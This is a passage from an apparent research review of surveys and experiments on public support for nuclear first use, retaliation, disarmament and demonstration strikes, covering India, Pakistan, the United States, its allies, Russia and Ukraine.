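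People gave varied reasons for their choices. Some chose the low-yield weapon to spare civilians, and one Pakistani explained, "Because India used a low-yield bomb, we should do the same". Among Indians who meant to calm the conflict, 67% gave a reason that involved restraint, such as avoiding a wider war. Among those who meant to escalate it, 27.5% mentioned revenge or deserved punishment, compared with 11.3% of other Indians. The corresponding figures for Pakistanis were 30.2% and 8.7%.

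The researchers also asked how warmly people felt toward their compatriots and toward citizens of other countries, and subtracted the second score from the first. The difference could run from −1 to +1, and they counted anything above 0.7 as high. About 5% of respondents had a high difference when the comparison was with Americans, Britons, Chinese and Russians, but 53% of Indians and 42% of Pakistanis did when it was with citizens of the rival country. Respondents with a high difference toward the rival were more likely than others to choose the high-yield strike, by 10 points in India and 11 in Pakistan.

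That difference disappeared among people who had heard what the weapons do, including the fire and radiation. In the samples as a whole, the descriptions had little effect. They moved about 5% of Indians from the high-yield to the conventional strike, but only in the version with a conventional attack, and had no clear effect in Pakistan. The South Asian experiments measured preference, so the closest comparison is with the 8-point drop in preference in Koch and Wells's American experiment, where a description of the harm to civilians also cut approval by 32 points.

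The Indian answers are discouraging for Pakistan's strategy of relying on small nuclear weapons to make India cautious. Most respondents chose a nuclear response whether or not Pakistan had used a nuclear weapon. The researchers conclude that the Indian public would be more likely to goad its leaders than to restrain them. That is a fair reading of the survey, but the interviews took place two years before the four-day conflict of May 2025, when India and Pakistan struck each other's territory. The conflict could have made people angrier or more afraid.

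### When another country uses the bomb

Leaders who consider using a nuclear weapon may worry about foreign publics as well as their own. In 1950, NSC 68, an influential American policy paper on the Cold War, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that more people abroad would doubt it was just, particularly in Western Europe. Carnegie Mellon University's *Could "No Nukes!" Be a Historical Artifact?* recounts that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, feared nuclear use "would surely cost us our allies".

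Schwartz (2024), in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, tested whether people judge a foreign country's nuclear strike more harshly than their own country's. He ran three survey experiments in the United States and one in India, adapting stories from Press, Sagan and Valentino in which the attacker was always the respondent's own government. Schwartz varied only the attacker, which could be the respondent's own country, an ally or partner, or a country that was neither.

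Schwartz expected people to judge an ally's strike as they would their own country's. Drawing on Fiske and Rai's idea of virtuous violence, he argued that people see allies as part of their own group, so an ally's strike on a common enemy can look like a moral act of protection. Consistent with this, he found no statistically significant difference between a strike by one's own government and a strike by an ally or partner, either in how many people approved or in how many thought it ethical.

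People were less supportive of nuclear use when the attacker was not an ally or partner, although many still approved. They were also less supportive when such a country used conventional weapons, so the drop doesn't seem to come from a nuclear taboo that applies only to foreigners. People seem to distrust the use of force by outsiders, whatever the weapon.

Schwartz concludes that NSC 68 and many later policymakers were wrong about their allies. His evidence weakens their assumption, but he asked Americans and Indians about strikes by other countries, while NSC 68 was concerned with how West Europeans would react to an American strike. Americans who are used to the idea of their country's arsenal might forgive a British nuclear strike more easily than Belgians would forgive an American one. A difference that is not statistically significant may also be real but too small for the sample to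 detect.

Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries for *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026). They asked whether people would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons in response to an attack on one of its allies. If the attack was nuclear, a majority approved in every country, including those that are not American allies. If it was conventional, 53% of the whole sample approved.

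American leaders could therefore expect considerable foreign support for a nuclear strike in defense of an ally. They could expect less for a strike like the one on Mashhad, which would deliberately kill civilians without defending anyone's territory. Nearly half the sample did not approve even of a nuclear strike to defend an ally from a conventional attack, and losing the support of half of an allied public would be a serious problem for an alliance.

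Another form of Dulles's fear is compatible with Schwartz's finding. Much of the world is neither an ally nor a partner of the United States, and Schwartz's results suggest that publics there would be more critical.

### Wanting both deterrence and abolition

Sukin and her co-authors ran their survey in June 2023 to examine why some surveys find that Western publics would support nuclear strikes, while others find that the same publics want to abolish nuclear weapons. In one American survey, 65% wanted to eliminate them through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans possessing, using or threatening to use them.

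A strong majority supported the treaty in every country surveyed. Support was about 75% in countries that the United States has promised to protect with its nuclear weapons, and 77% in non-nuclear countries without that promise. Yet in eight of the 24 countries, a clear majority wanted their own government to build nuclear weapons or, in India's case, to build more. The table covers countries for which the researchers report both the share who wanted this and the share who strongly disagreed that using nuclear weapons can be morally justified.

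| Country | Strongly disagree that nuclear use can be moral | Want their own country to build nuclear weapons, or more of them |
|---|---|---|
| India | 25% | 75% |
| Indonesia | 26% | 62% |
| Nigeria | 27% | 56% |
| Saudi Arabia | 31% | 79% |
| Taiwan | 35% | 60% |
| France | 36% | 39% |
| Egypt | 37% | 85% |
| United States | 38% | 34% |
| South Africa | 41% | 38% |
| Britain | 44% | 36% |
| South Korea | 50% | 69% |
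| Turkey | 53% | 66% |
| Mexico | 61% | 41% |

In South Korea, 50% strongly reject the idea that nuclear use can be moral and 69% want the country to have the bomb. These shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% of South Koreans, or roughly one in five, must hold both views.

Sukin and colleagues suggest several ways a person could consistently support both nuclear deterrence and disarmament. Someone might want deterrence for their own country and disarmament for everyone else. Someone might want abolition in the long run and protection until then, as several American presidents have. Or someone might prefer abolition but accept deterrence if abolition proves impossible.

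The researchers combined the answers into two scores from 0 to 3, one for deterrence and one for disarmament, and found that a majority in every country scored above 0 on both. This slightly exaggerates the contradiction. Someone who supports the treaty, wants the United States to shrink its arsenal, and would approve of a nuclear response to a nuclear attack on an ally scores 2 on disarmament and 1 on deterrence. The researchers class this as moderate disagreement, but a person can consistently want fewer weapons and think that a nuclear attack deserves a nuclear response. The treaty question also mentioned no drawback, such as losing American protection, which made it easy to say yes.

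Another possibility is that some people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, and so would support both the treaty and a bomb for their own country. The researchers dropped inattentive respondents and found the same pattern among veterans, people with graduate degrees and people who often read about politics. These results make ignorance an unlikely explanation, but they do not entirely rule out a habit of agreeing.

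The survey was observational, so it can show that the same people hold both views but not why. Researchers could test whether people want abolition only for others, for example, by asking a random half of respondents about a treaty that binds everyone and the other half about one that binds only their rivals.

### Which differences between countries are real

This survey averaged about 1,135 respondents per country, so the margin of error on a difference between two countries is about 4 points. France (36%) and the United States (38%) are therefore indistinguishable on the moral question, while Britain (44%) is probably a little more opposed to nuclear use than either. Dill and colleagues found the same order with a different method, so it is likely to be real, but the differences are small. For these Western publics, the situation matters more than nationality. Changing the conventional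 strike's chance of success moved American preferences by 32 points in the Al Qaeda experiment, about five times the gap between Britain and the United States on the moral question.

British reluctance still matters when interpreting studies that use only British respondents, such as the experiment on automated nuclear threats in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025).

The gap between India, at 25% on the moral question, and Slovakia, at 70%, is far too large to be chance. India also stands out in the Kashmir experiment, which other researchers ran with a different sample and interview method. Since the two results agree, Indians are probably more willing than Europeans to consider nuclear use, though some of the gap may come from the wording.

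Braut-Hegghammer (2023), in *Birds of a Feather?*, looks to a country's external threats, domestic politics and leaders' maneuvering to explain such differences. She argues that willingness to use nuclear weapons is less likely to be exceptional among the newer nuclear states. A dangerous neighbor can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan and South Korea both have a nuclear-armed adversary nearby and rely on American protection, but their publics differ. The share who strongly rejected the idea that nuclear use can be moral was 35% in Taiwan and 50% in South Korea.

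Translation may account for some of the smaller gaps. The Kashmir survey used "low-yield, tactical nuclear bomb" in English. The Hindi version means roughly "low-blast" atomic bombs, while the Urdu version means "light-weight or small atomic weapons", which could sound less frightening. Interviewers in Pakistan reported that people generally understood the term, so the difference probably didn't matter much. A word like "moral" may be harder to translate consistently across 24 countries, since it can suggest religious duty in one place and ordinary decency in another.

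Researchers also reached people in different ways, interviewing Pakistanis door to door and Indians by telephone. Pakistanis interviewed in person may have felt pressure to look loyal by choosing a harsh reply, which would raise the Pakistani figures. But Pakistanis were less willing than Indians to use nuclear weapons first, so removing that pressure would probably widen the gap. The 24-country survey recruited respondents online and matched them to each population only by age and gender. In countries where many people are offline, such as Nigeria, its results may describe a more urban and educated group than the public as a whole.

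## Support for retaliation after a nuclear attack

In most first-use experiments, respondents decide whether their country should use nuclear weapons against an enemy that has not used them. After a nuclear attack, the warning that a strike would set a precedent, which held up best in Sagan and Valentino's message experiments, is much less persuasive because the enemy has already used nuclear weapons. People would also be angrier than respondents reading a story about a distant war. They would have good reason to expect another attack, since a country that has used one nuclear weapon probably has more.

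These changes support two rival predictions. One is that the public will demand nuclear retaliation because people are angry, think the punishment should match the crime, or believe that nothing else will stop the attacker from doing it again. The other is that people will fear another nuclear attack and oppose anything that might provoke one. Koch and Wells found that Americans are less willing to use nuclear weapons when the enemy is likely to retaliate, which favors the second prediction.

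Some notation makes the disagreement clearer. Let *r* be how much more a person values punishing the attacker with a nuclear weapon than with a conventional one, and *H* how bad another nuclear attack on their own side would be. Let *q*ₙ and *q*꜀ be the chances of such an attack after a nuclear and a conventional reply. The person prefers the nuclear reply when

*r* > (*q*ₙ − *q*꜀) × *H*.

Someone who expects a nuclear reply to deter the enemy thinks *q*ₙ is smaller than *q*꜀. The right-hand side is then negative, so they will favor nuclear retaliation even without wanting revenge. Someone who expects a nuclear reply to cause escalation thinks *q*ₙ is larger, and will favor it only if they want punishment badly enough, as the most punitive respondents in the Iran experiment might. Two equally frightened people can therefore disagree about whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

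"Retaliation" can also mean replying with conventional weapons, with one small warhead or with most of a country's arsenal. The Kashmir experiment is unusual in separating these. Most Pakistani respondents who wanted a nuclear reply to a low-yield strike chose the low-yield weapon. Most polls refer only to "nuclear weapons" or a "nuclear response", so people who agree may be imagining anything from a single explosion to a full-scale war.

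### An attack on the United States

Most Americans accept nuclear retaliation in principle. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,148 adult citizens which of three statements came closest to their view, 56% chose using nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, 21% chose never using them, and 7% chose using them in some circumstances even without a nuclear attack. When YouGov asked about retaliation directly in March 2024, 62% supported a nuclear response to a nuclear attack on the United States and 19% opposed it, while only 17% supported an American first strike.

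Support for retaliation is much lower when people can choose another response. In February 2024, YouGov described several nuclear attacks to 1,000 citizens and asked for the best response to each.

| Nuclear attack on | Nuclear retaliation | Declare war without using nuclear weapons | Act, but short of declaring war |
|---|---|---|---|
| a US city | 38% | 27% | not given |
| a US military target (small weapon) | 27% | 30% | not given |
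| a city in Taiwan | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| a Taiwanese military target (small weapon) | 11% | 22% | 27% |
| a city in Ukraine | 13% | 22% | 28% |
| a Ukrainian military target (small weapon) | 11% | 21% | 30% |

Asked about a hypothetical attack on an American city, 65% of respondents wanted war of some kind, but only 38% wanted to use nuclear weapons. A month later, in March, 62% supported a nuclear response. The gap is too large to be sampling error, and the March question did not mention a city, which should have lowered support, if anything. More likely, many Americans would approve of nuclear retaliation but prefer another response. The same difference between approval and preference appeared in the first-use experiments.

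Support for nuclear retaliation also depends on the size of the enemy's attack. After a small strike on an American military target, only 27% of Americans wanted nuclear retaliation, 11 points fewer than after a strike on a city, and slightly more chose a non-nuclear war. This scenario is the closest in these polls to a limited nuclear strike on the United States. A leader who responded to it without nuclear weapons would be doing what most Americans wanted.

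Many Americans also oppose letting the president decide alone. In the 2025 poll, 42% wanted the president to need congressional approval for any use of nuclear weapons, 34% wanted an exception for retaliation, and 11% thought the president should never need approval. So fewer than half would let the president retaliate without asking Congress, although a vote would rule out an immediate reply. Distrust of Donald Trump probably explains some of this opposition, since 53% had little or no confidence in his ability to make good decisions about nuclear weapons.

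### An attack on an ally

The United States has promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy known as extended deterrence or the nuclear umbrella. The American public is lukewarm about keeping this promise. Sullivan's *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies* reports on a survey that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organization, conducted in late March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Council reminded Americans of the commitment to NATO and asked when they would support using nuclear weapons.

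| Enemy's attack | On the United States | On a NATO ally |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 72% | 44% |
| Chemical or biological | 54% | 31% |

Americans' support for retaliation was higher after a nuclear attack than after a chemical or biological one, by 18 points when the United States was the victim and by 13 points when an ally was. The victim's identity mattered more. Support was 28 points higher when the United States was attacked than when an ally was if the attack was nuclear, and 23 points higher if it was chemical or biological. This preference was even clearer in the 2024 YouGov survey, where a small nuclear strike on an American military target produced twice as much support for nuclear retaliation as the destruction of a Ukrainian city.

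The bottom row technically measures support for first use, because the enemy has not used a nuclear weapon. Yet 54% would support a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack on the United States, while 17% supported an American first strike in YouGov's 2024 poll. People seem to take "first strike" to mean an unprovoked attack, so the distinction they draw between retaliation and first use may depend largely on whether the enemy attacked first, whatever weapon it used.

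A second Chicago Council survey, a few days later, asked about a Russian attack on a U.S. ally such as Poland or Germany. About 15% of Americans would support using nuclear weapons against Russia without conditions, and 23% only if Russia had used them first. Another 27% would support using them only to defend the United States, and 33% would never support it. About four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats were willing to use nuclear weapons for the ally, whereas the parties were more than 20 points apart in the Iran scenario.

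Alliances do have a large effect on support for conventional defense. *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support* (Tomz, Weeks and Bansak, 2023) describes an experiment on 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia attacked Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden, and the researchers randomly varied whether the victim belonged to NATO. Voters in every country were far more willing to use military force to defend a member. An alliance can therefore increase support for fighting for a foreign country without increasing support for using nuclear weapons to defend it.

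The 24-country survey by Sukin and colleagues found more support for nuclear retaliation. In June 2023, between 62% and 87% of respondents in each of 20 countries, including the United States, approved of an American nuclear response to a nuclear attack on an ally, and between 30% and 67% approved when the attack was conventional. The lowest figure for a nuclear attack is 18 points above the 44% that the Chicago Council found among Americans fifteen months earlier.

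The results may differ partly because the 24-country survey asked about approval of an American action and used looser sampling. Opinion could also have hardened during the war in Ukraine, although YouGov's low figures come from 2024. Nobody has asked the same sample both questions, and such checks are rare in this field. Kause and colleagues found only some evidence that research on people's responses to nuclear weapons was developing from isolated studies into a coordinated field.

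In three countries, the survey asked about an attack on the respondents' own country.

| Country attacked | Approve of a US nuclear reply to a nuclear attack | Approve of a US nuclear reply to a conventional attack |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 77% | 59% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 54% |
| India | 54% | 43% |

A nuclear attack raised approval by 11 to 22 points, close to the effect in the Chicago Council poll. India's figures are low given how willing its public was to use nuclear weapons in the Kashmir experiment. This may be because India has its own arsenal and no American guarantee, so some Indians who want nuclear retaliation may not want the United States to carry it out.

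### An emergency alert about North Korea

The most direct experiment on allies, Allison, Herzog and Ko's *Under the Umbrella* (2022), found much less warlike attitudes than the 24-country survey did. It used nationally representative samples from the United States, Japan and South Korea, with 6,623 participants in total.

Respondents saw realistic emergency alerts, like those governments send to phones, instead of a news article about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. An alert gives people little background and no time to get used to the idea of war, so it is probably closer than a news article to how most people would first hear of a nuclear attack. The researchers compared reactions to attacks with and without nuclear weapons, and to attacks that did and did not kill American troops.

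The experiment used North Korea as the attacker because it was a "most-likely case" for nuclear retaliation, one where conditions so favor public support that its absence would be strong evidence against a theory predicting it. The victim was an ally that the United States had promised to protect, and the attacker was a hostile dictatorship that had fired first. Earlier experiments had also found Americans willing to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none.

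Support for nuclear retaliation was low in all three countries, although the level differed among them. Both rival predictions are partly right, because support rose when North Korea had used nuclear weapons first, consistent with the first prediction, but most people still did not want to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Deaths among American troops did not change Americans' demand for nuclear retaliation, which surprised the researchers. The United States keeps troops in South Korea and Japan partly as a "tripwire". They are too few to win a war alone, but an enemy that attacks the ally will probably kill some of them, and their deaths are supposed to make the American public insist on a response. This makes it easier for allies to believe the American promise of nuclear retaliation. If soldiers' deaths do not increase the demand for nuclear retaliation, the tripwire does not support that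 promise as intended, though it could still increase the demand for a conventional war.

The result also seems to conflict with the Iran experiments, where support for a nuclear strike rose steadily with the number of soldiers at risk. In the Iran story, a strike would save living soldiers, whereas tripwire troops are already dead when the public has to decide, so a strike could only avenge them. Together, the experiments suggest that Americans will accept a great deal of killing to rescue their soldiers and much less to avenge them. This is an inference from two different studies, and an experiment that varied rescue and revenge in the same story could test it.

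The low Japanese support is the hardest to reconcile with the 24-country survey, in which 77% of Japanese respondents approved of a nuclear reply to a nuclear attack on Japan. The timing may matter, because Herzog (2019) was already presenting results from *What if North Korea Attacked* in September 2019, more than two years before Russia invaded Ukraine. The format probably matters too, since someone answering a single question about American policy can approve of retaliation in principle, while someone reading an alert about missiles in the air may think more about where the next ones will land, as the second prediction would suggest.

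Distance may explain the difference in South Korea. The 24-country survey asked South Koreans about a Russian attack on a NATO country, so the nuclear retaliation they approved of would have taken place far away. A nuclear strike on North Korea would hit a neighboring country where many South Koreans have relatives, and could lead to more missile attacks on Seoul.

Herzog also warned in the 2019 talk that if Americans and the ally's public want different responses, the two governments will have trouble coordinating during a crisis.

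### Wanting the threat and wanting the strike

*Growing Divergence* (2025) cites a poll in which the share of South Koreans who thought Washington would use nuclear weapons to defend their country, even if North Korea could hit the American mainland, fell from 51.3% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024. When another poll asked South Koreans to choose between hosting American troops and having their own nuclear weapons, more chose the weapons.

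Some South Korean experts and citizens want the United States to announce that it will respond to any North Korean nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they worry that Kim Jong Un might think he could survive a conventional response, or might see it as a sign that the United States is afraid to escalate.

This is support for threatening nuclear retaliation, and people can want the threat without wanting anyone to carry it out. The threat may prevent a war, but once an attack has happened it has failed, and retaliation has to be worth the new deaths and the risk of further strikes. In the notation above, a person can hope that Kim believes *r* is large while their own *r* is small. The low support in the emergency-alert experiment fits this, since participants considered retaliation when the threat had already failed.

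A leader who makes such a promise may still lose public approval by breaking it. Some scholars argue that even vague nuclear threats create a "commitment trap", in which a president has to use nuclear weapons to avoid looking weak to voters. Rosendorf's *The “Commitment Trap” Revisited* reports an experiment on 1,000 Americans, who disapproved when a leader backed down from an explicit threat but not from an ambiguous one. The clear promise that some South Koreans want would therefore put more public pressure on a president to retaliate than the vaguer language American leaders have usually preferred.

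### The nuclear-winter poll

Learning that a nuclear war would be worse than they thought raises people's *H*, so the formula also predicts that it will change their minds about retaliation. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) tested a similar prediction. Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities rose high into the atmosphere and blocked sunlight for years, ruining harvests far from the war.

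The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group at the University of Cambridge, recruited 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States through Prolific on January 25, 2023. Half the respondents in each country answered questions about nuclear winter, then looked for a minute at two infographics based on a 2022 study. The study estimated that a war in which the United States and Russia used all their deployed warheads could starve five billion people within three years. The infographics also gave estimates for smaller wars, and respondents learned that scientists disagree about the scale. The other half, the control group, went straight to the scenario.

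All respondents then read two news items dated July 2023. In the first, Ukraine fires 40 missiles deep into Russia and President Putin promises a "terrible retaliation". Three fictional experts argue about what the West should do if Russia uses nuclear weapons. One says a proportional nuclear response is essential to restore deterrence. Another thinks a nuclear exchange would be very hard to keep limited, and wants NATO to join the war and drive Russian forces out of Ukraine. The third thinks Russia would be most open to a settlement just after a nuclear strike. In the second item, Russia explodes three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people.

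Respondents rated five responses separately, so they could support several. Support for a nuclear strike on Russia was 19.5% in Britain and 19.3% in the United States, and fewer than 5% in either country supported it strongly. Pushing for strict global sanctions had the support of 84% of Britons and 78% of Americans. Non-nuclear strikes on Russian forces in Ukraine and a big increase in military supplies also had much more support than a nuclear strike. Before rating the options, all respondents read that the more forceful ones carried a higher risk of a wider nuclear war, which probably lowered support for them.

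The researchers found that people who had seen the infographics were less likely to support nuclear retaliation. The reported falls of about 13% in Britain and 16% in the United States are relative changes, equal to about 3 and 4 percentage points. The table gives the share supporting a nuclear strike. The rows for other respondents are calculated from Ingram's counts.

| Group | Control group | Saw the infographics |
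|---|---|---|
| Britain, everyone | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| British Conservative voters | 33.3% | 22.3% |
| Other British respondents | 18.7% | 17.2% |
| United States, everyone | 21.1% | 17.5% |
| US Democratic voters | 24.6% | 15.8% |
| Other US respondents | 17.2% | 19.6% |

The drop in each country could be due to chance, although Ingram calls the results statistically significant. With 750 people in each half of a country's sample, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. Pooling the two countries gives a drop of 3.3 points with a margin of 2.8, so there is probably a small effect.

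The entire American drop came from Democrats. Among everyone else, support rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. Support among Conservatives fell 11 points, but that figure is based on fewer than 125 people in each half and could also be due to chance. Ingram emphasizes Democrats and Conservatives because they voted for the parties then in government. A researcher who compares many subgroups will usually find a few with big changes, so a new poll would have to repeat the result before anyone relied on it.

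The average effect may be so small partly because the information affects people differently depending on what they expect a nuclear response to do. Learning that a full-scale war would starve billions gives people a reason to oppose a nuclear strike if they think it would lead to that war, but a reason to support one if they agree with the first invented expert that it would deter Russia. The researchers asked people afterwards how much the risk of all-out nuclear war had affected their answers, but not which response they thought would make such a war more likely.

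Besides seeing the infographics, the informed half had just estimated how many people a major nuclear war would kill by explosions, radiation and starvation. The control group made no such estimate, so some of the drop could come simply from thinking about millions of deaths. Koch and Wells found a bigger drop in preference when they described injuries to civilians, but their scenario was about first use.

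In the control group, Democrats were more willing to use nuclear weapons than other Americans, the reverse of the pattern in the Iran scenario. Conservative voters in Britain were also more willing than other Britons. Both groups had a leader in power who strongly backed Ukraine, and the enemy was Russia. This suggests that support for retaliation depends partly on who the enemy is and who is in power, as well as on general attitudes to force.

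### Retaliating or giving in

None of these polls and experiments asked whether people would rather meet the attacker's demands. The Cambridge poll came closest by including an ultimatum telling Russia to accept a ceasefire and negotiate or "suffer a devastating response", but that is a threat rather than a concession. If fear of the next strike is as powerful as the second prediction suggests, some people should want to give in, but a survey that offers only ways to retaliate cannot measure how many.

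An experiment by Lauren Sukin and Sam Seitz, described at the University of Oxford in March 2026 under the title *How to End a Nuclear War*, would fill this gap. American adults read about a hypothetical attack on the United States. The attacker uses either conventional or nuclear weapons and hits conventional military bases, nuclear facilities or civilian facilities. Respondents then choose between concession and retaliation, and say what form retaliation should take, including whether it should be nuclear, and how intense it should be. They also give their reasons for and against nuclear use and describe their emotions, both on fixed scales and in their own words. Sukin and Seitz preregistered the study but do not appear to have published any results as of December 2026.

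Comparing a nuclear with a conventional attack on the same kind of target would test the two predictions. The nuclear attack should increase support for retaliation and reduce support for concession if anger dominates, and do the opposite if fear dominates. It could also increase support for both by moving people away from the middle, in which case the average answer might barely change even though the public had become more divided. Varying the target should also be informative, because an attack on civilians ought to cause the most anger, while an attack on nuclear facilities could leave people afraid for cities that the enemy has so far spared.

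Measuring emotions will help explain respondents' answers, but it cannot establish that the emotions caused those answers. Sukin and Seitz randomly assign the attack, not the anger or fear that follows it, so angry respondents may differ in other ways from fearful ones. Some respondents may also describe themselves as angry because they have just chosen to retaliate.

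## Demonstration strikes and the choice to give in

Whether a demonstration strike makes a country concede depends partly on what its public, and the publics of any allies it relies on, want to do next. Sukin and Seitz's experiment on concession and retaliation should provide evidence on this once they publish results. For now, the best evidence comes from surveys of people on both sides of the war in Ukraine, where Russian officials have made nuclear threats since 2022.

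### Would Russians back a demonstration?

Many Western analysts worry that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if it were losing a war against NATO in the Baltics. The idea, often called "escalate to de-escalate", is that one or a few nuclear explosions would make NATO stop fighting for fear of more. *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (Smetana and Onderco 2023) tested whether Russians would support such a strike. In 2021, a representative sample of 1,507 Russians read different versions of a story in which Moscow considers a limited strike to avoid defeat. In some versions the weapon would explode in an unpopulated area as a demonstration, and in others it would hit a NATO base. Some respondents read about conventional missiles instead.

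Russians were significantly more averse to nuclear strikes than to conventional ones, and an overwhelming majority preferred to risk defeat. They disapproved of a demonstration strike about as much as of a nuclear strike on a target. In a conference summary of the same experiment, Smetana and Onderco report that support did not change significantly when NATO had already fired missiles at Russian territory.

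If Russians objected mainly to the deaths a nuclear weapon would cause, the demonstration should have been much more popular. Their answers fit the American evidence that people object partly to the weapon itself. But the Russian respondents might also have been thinking about what would happen next. If NATO ignored the demonstration, Russia would have to back down or use a second weapon on a real target. In every version of the scenario, respondents worried most about civilian casualties and victims' suffering. That is odd for an explosion where nobody lives, unless they doubted it would be harmless or expected worse to follow.

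In June 2024, more than two years into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Smetana and Onderco ran a second experiment with the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organization. It covered 1,600 adults in 137 towns and villages. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports the results.

| Nuclear use the government is considering | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
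| Strike on a NATO base in Poland, to avoid defeat in the Baltics | 29% | 71% |
| Strike on a military target in Ukraine, to avoid losing Crimea | 28% | 72% |
| Demonstration explosion over the Black Sea | 36% | 64% |

This time the demonstration was somewhat more popular than the strikes, though almost two-thirds of respondents rejected it. If the researchers divided the sample equally among these three versions, about 530 people read each one, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them is about 6 points. The gap of 7 or 8 points is therefore probably real, but small considering that the strikes kill soldiers and the demonstration is meant to kill nobody. A Russian foreign policy expert had publicly proposed a demonstration explosion a few weeks earlier as a way to convince opponents that Moscow was willing to escalate.

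Smetana and Onderco conclude that Russians' belief in the nuclear taboo appears rather firm. Their evidence is better than most because respondents who rejected nuclear use had to accept losing a war or losing Crimea, whereas Americans in the Al Qaeda experiment only had to accept a lower chance of destroying a laboratory. But fear of NATO could also explain the Russians' answers. Smetana and Onderco argue that fear can't be the whole explanation, since Russians were just as opposed to a strike on Ukraine, which NATO has not promised to defend with nuclear weapons.

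That argument would be stronger if Russians expected NATO to do nothing after a strike on Ukraine. In May 2024, the Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in an interview that the United States had warned Russia against any nuclear explosion, "even if it doesn't kill anybody". Sikorski said the threatened response was to destroy all Russian positions in Ukraine with conventional weapons, according to the Kyiv Independent's *More and more Russians think a nuclear strike on Ukraine is justified*. A Russian who believed this would have a practical reason to oppose even a demonstration strike.

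### Has the war changed Russian opinion?

Support for a strike on NATO was 28% in 2021 and 29% in 2024. According to Peace Research Center Prague, support held steady because talk of nuclear strikes on Russian television made the idea seem more normal, while the war made people more afraid of NATO's retaliation. This is plausible, but the totals would also have held steady if neither change had happened.

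Two surveys three years apart can also miss changes in opinion between and after them. The Levada Center regularly asks Russians whether using nuclear weapons in the war in Ukraine would be justified, and the answers have changed more than those in the two surveys. According to Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026), the share answering yes peaked at 39% in November 2024, fell to 24% in June 2025 and was 29% in June 2026, when 60% answered no. The experiment took place before the peak. However, Levada's question does not describe a particular strike or what Russia would lose without it, and no majority supported nuclear use in any of these polls.

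Russians who oppose nuclear use do not necessarily oppose the war. Levada Center's *Conflict with Ukraine* (2025) reports that in June 2025, when support for nuclear use was at its lowest, three-quarters of Russians backed their armed forces and two-thirds wanted peace talks. In another poll, described by Russia Matters, 59% supported escalating attacks if Russia could not achieve peace, and only 21% favored further concessions. Many Russians seem to support escalation without nuclear weapons.

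If fear of the authorities distorted the results of Smetana and Onderco's experiment in Russia, it more likely inflated support for nuclear use than hid it, because the cautious answer was probably to agree with a strike that the government was considering. It is reasonable to doubt polls in Russia, which punishes criticism of the war. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2023*, a survey of how people in different countries see threats, left Russia out that year because its organizers feared unreliable answers.

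### Ukrainians after an explosion over the Black Sea

The Munich Security Conference's pollsters did survey Ukraine, and included a question about how the country should respond to almost the same demonstration strike. They interviewed 1,000 Ukrainians between November 8 and 28, 2022, while Russia was bombing power stations. Blackouts kept people offline, so the pollsters added telephone interviews to their online survey. They asked, "In the following circumstances, do you think Ukraine should carry on fighting or surrender?"

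| Circumstance | Carry on fighting | Surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Regular conventional bombing of Ukrainian cities | 95% | 2–3% |
| Tactical nuclear weapon over the Black Sea | 91% | 4% |
| Tactical nuclear weapon on the battlefield | 89% | 5–6% |
| Tactical nuclear weapon against a Ukrainian city | 89% | 5–6% |

The remaining respondents did not know or refused to answer. A tactical nuclear weapon is designed for use in battle and is usually smaller than the weapons built to destroy cities.

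Ukrainians' support for fighting on was only 4 points lower after a hypothetical nuclear explosion over the sea than under the conventional bombing they were already enduring. Destroying a city lowered it by just 2 points more. The Munich Security Conference concludes in *Spotlight Ukraine* (2023) that Russian threats had not intimidated Ukrainians, and the poll supports that. Many respondents still took the danger seriously. In the same survey, 48% thought that an aggressor would use nuclear weapons within five years, and 48% felt that their country was unprepared for it.

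Chatham House (2023) discusses the possibility of Russia using a demonstration strike to frighten Ukraine into surrender, and quotes the analyst Jyri Lavikainen's warning that it could harden Ukrainian resolve instead. The poll shows that resolve would probably survive the strike. It does not show hardening, because more than nine in ten people already wanted to fight on, which left little room for an increase.

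This poll had no random assignment, and earlier answers may have influenced later ones. People who had told an interviewer that Ukraine should fight on while its cities burned may have been reluctant to say that an explosion at sea would change their minds.

The question also offered only two extreme options. "Surrender" presumably means accepting whatever Russia wants. Someone willing to give up Crimea or accept a ceasefire along the front line after a nuclear explosion would have to answer "carry on fighting" or "don't know". Other answers in the survey suggest that few Ukrainians would have accepted such terms at the time, since 93% found a ceasefire acceptable if Russia withdrew completely, including from Crimea, and most rejected any terms that left Crimea in Russian hands. But those answers were about the war as it was, and people might answer differently after a nuclear attack.

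Ukrainska Pravda's *89% of Ukrainians ready to fight back* (2023) slightly overstates the poll's result. The pollsters asked what Ukraine should do, so the 89% would include someone who wanted the army to keep fighting but planned to flee the country.

These Ukrainians had been fighting a full-scale invasion for almost nine months, and their army was winning back territory. Russia's attacks on civilians had shown them what occupation might mean. If a demonstration strike came at the start of a crisis, against a country not yet under attack, its people would have much less reason to hold out.

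### When Ukrainians can choose a compromise

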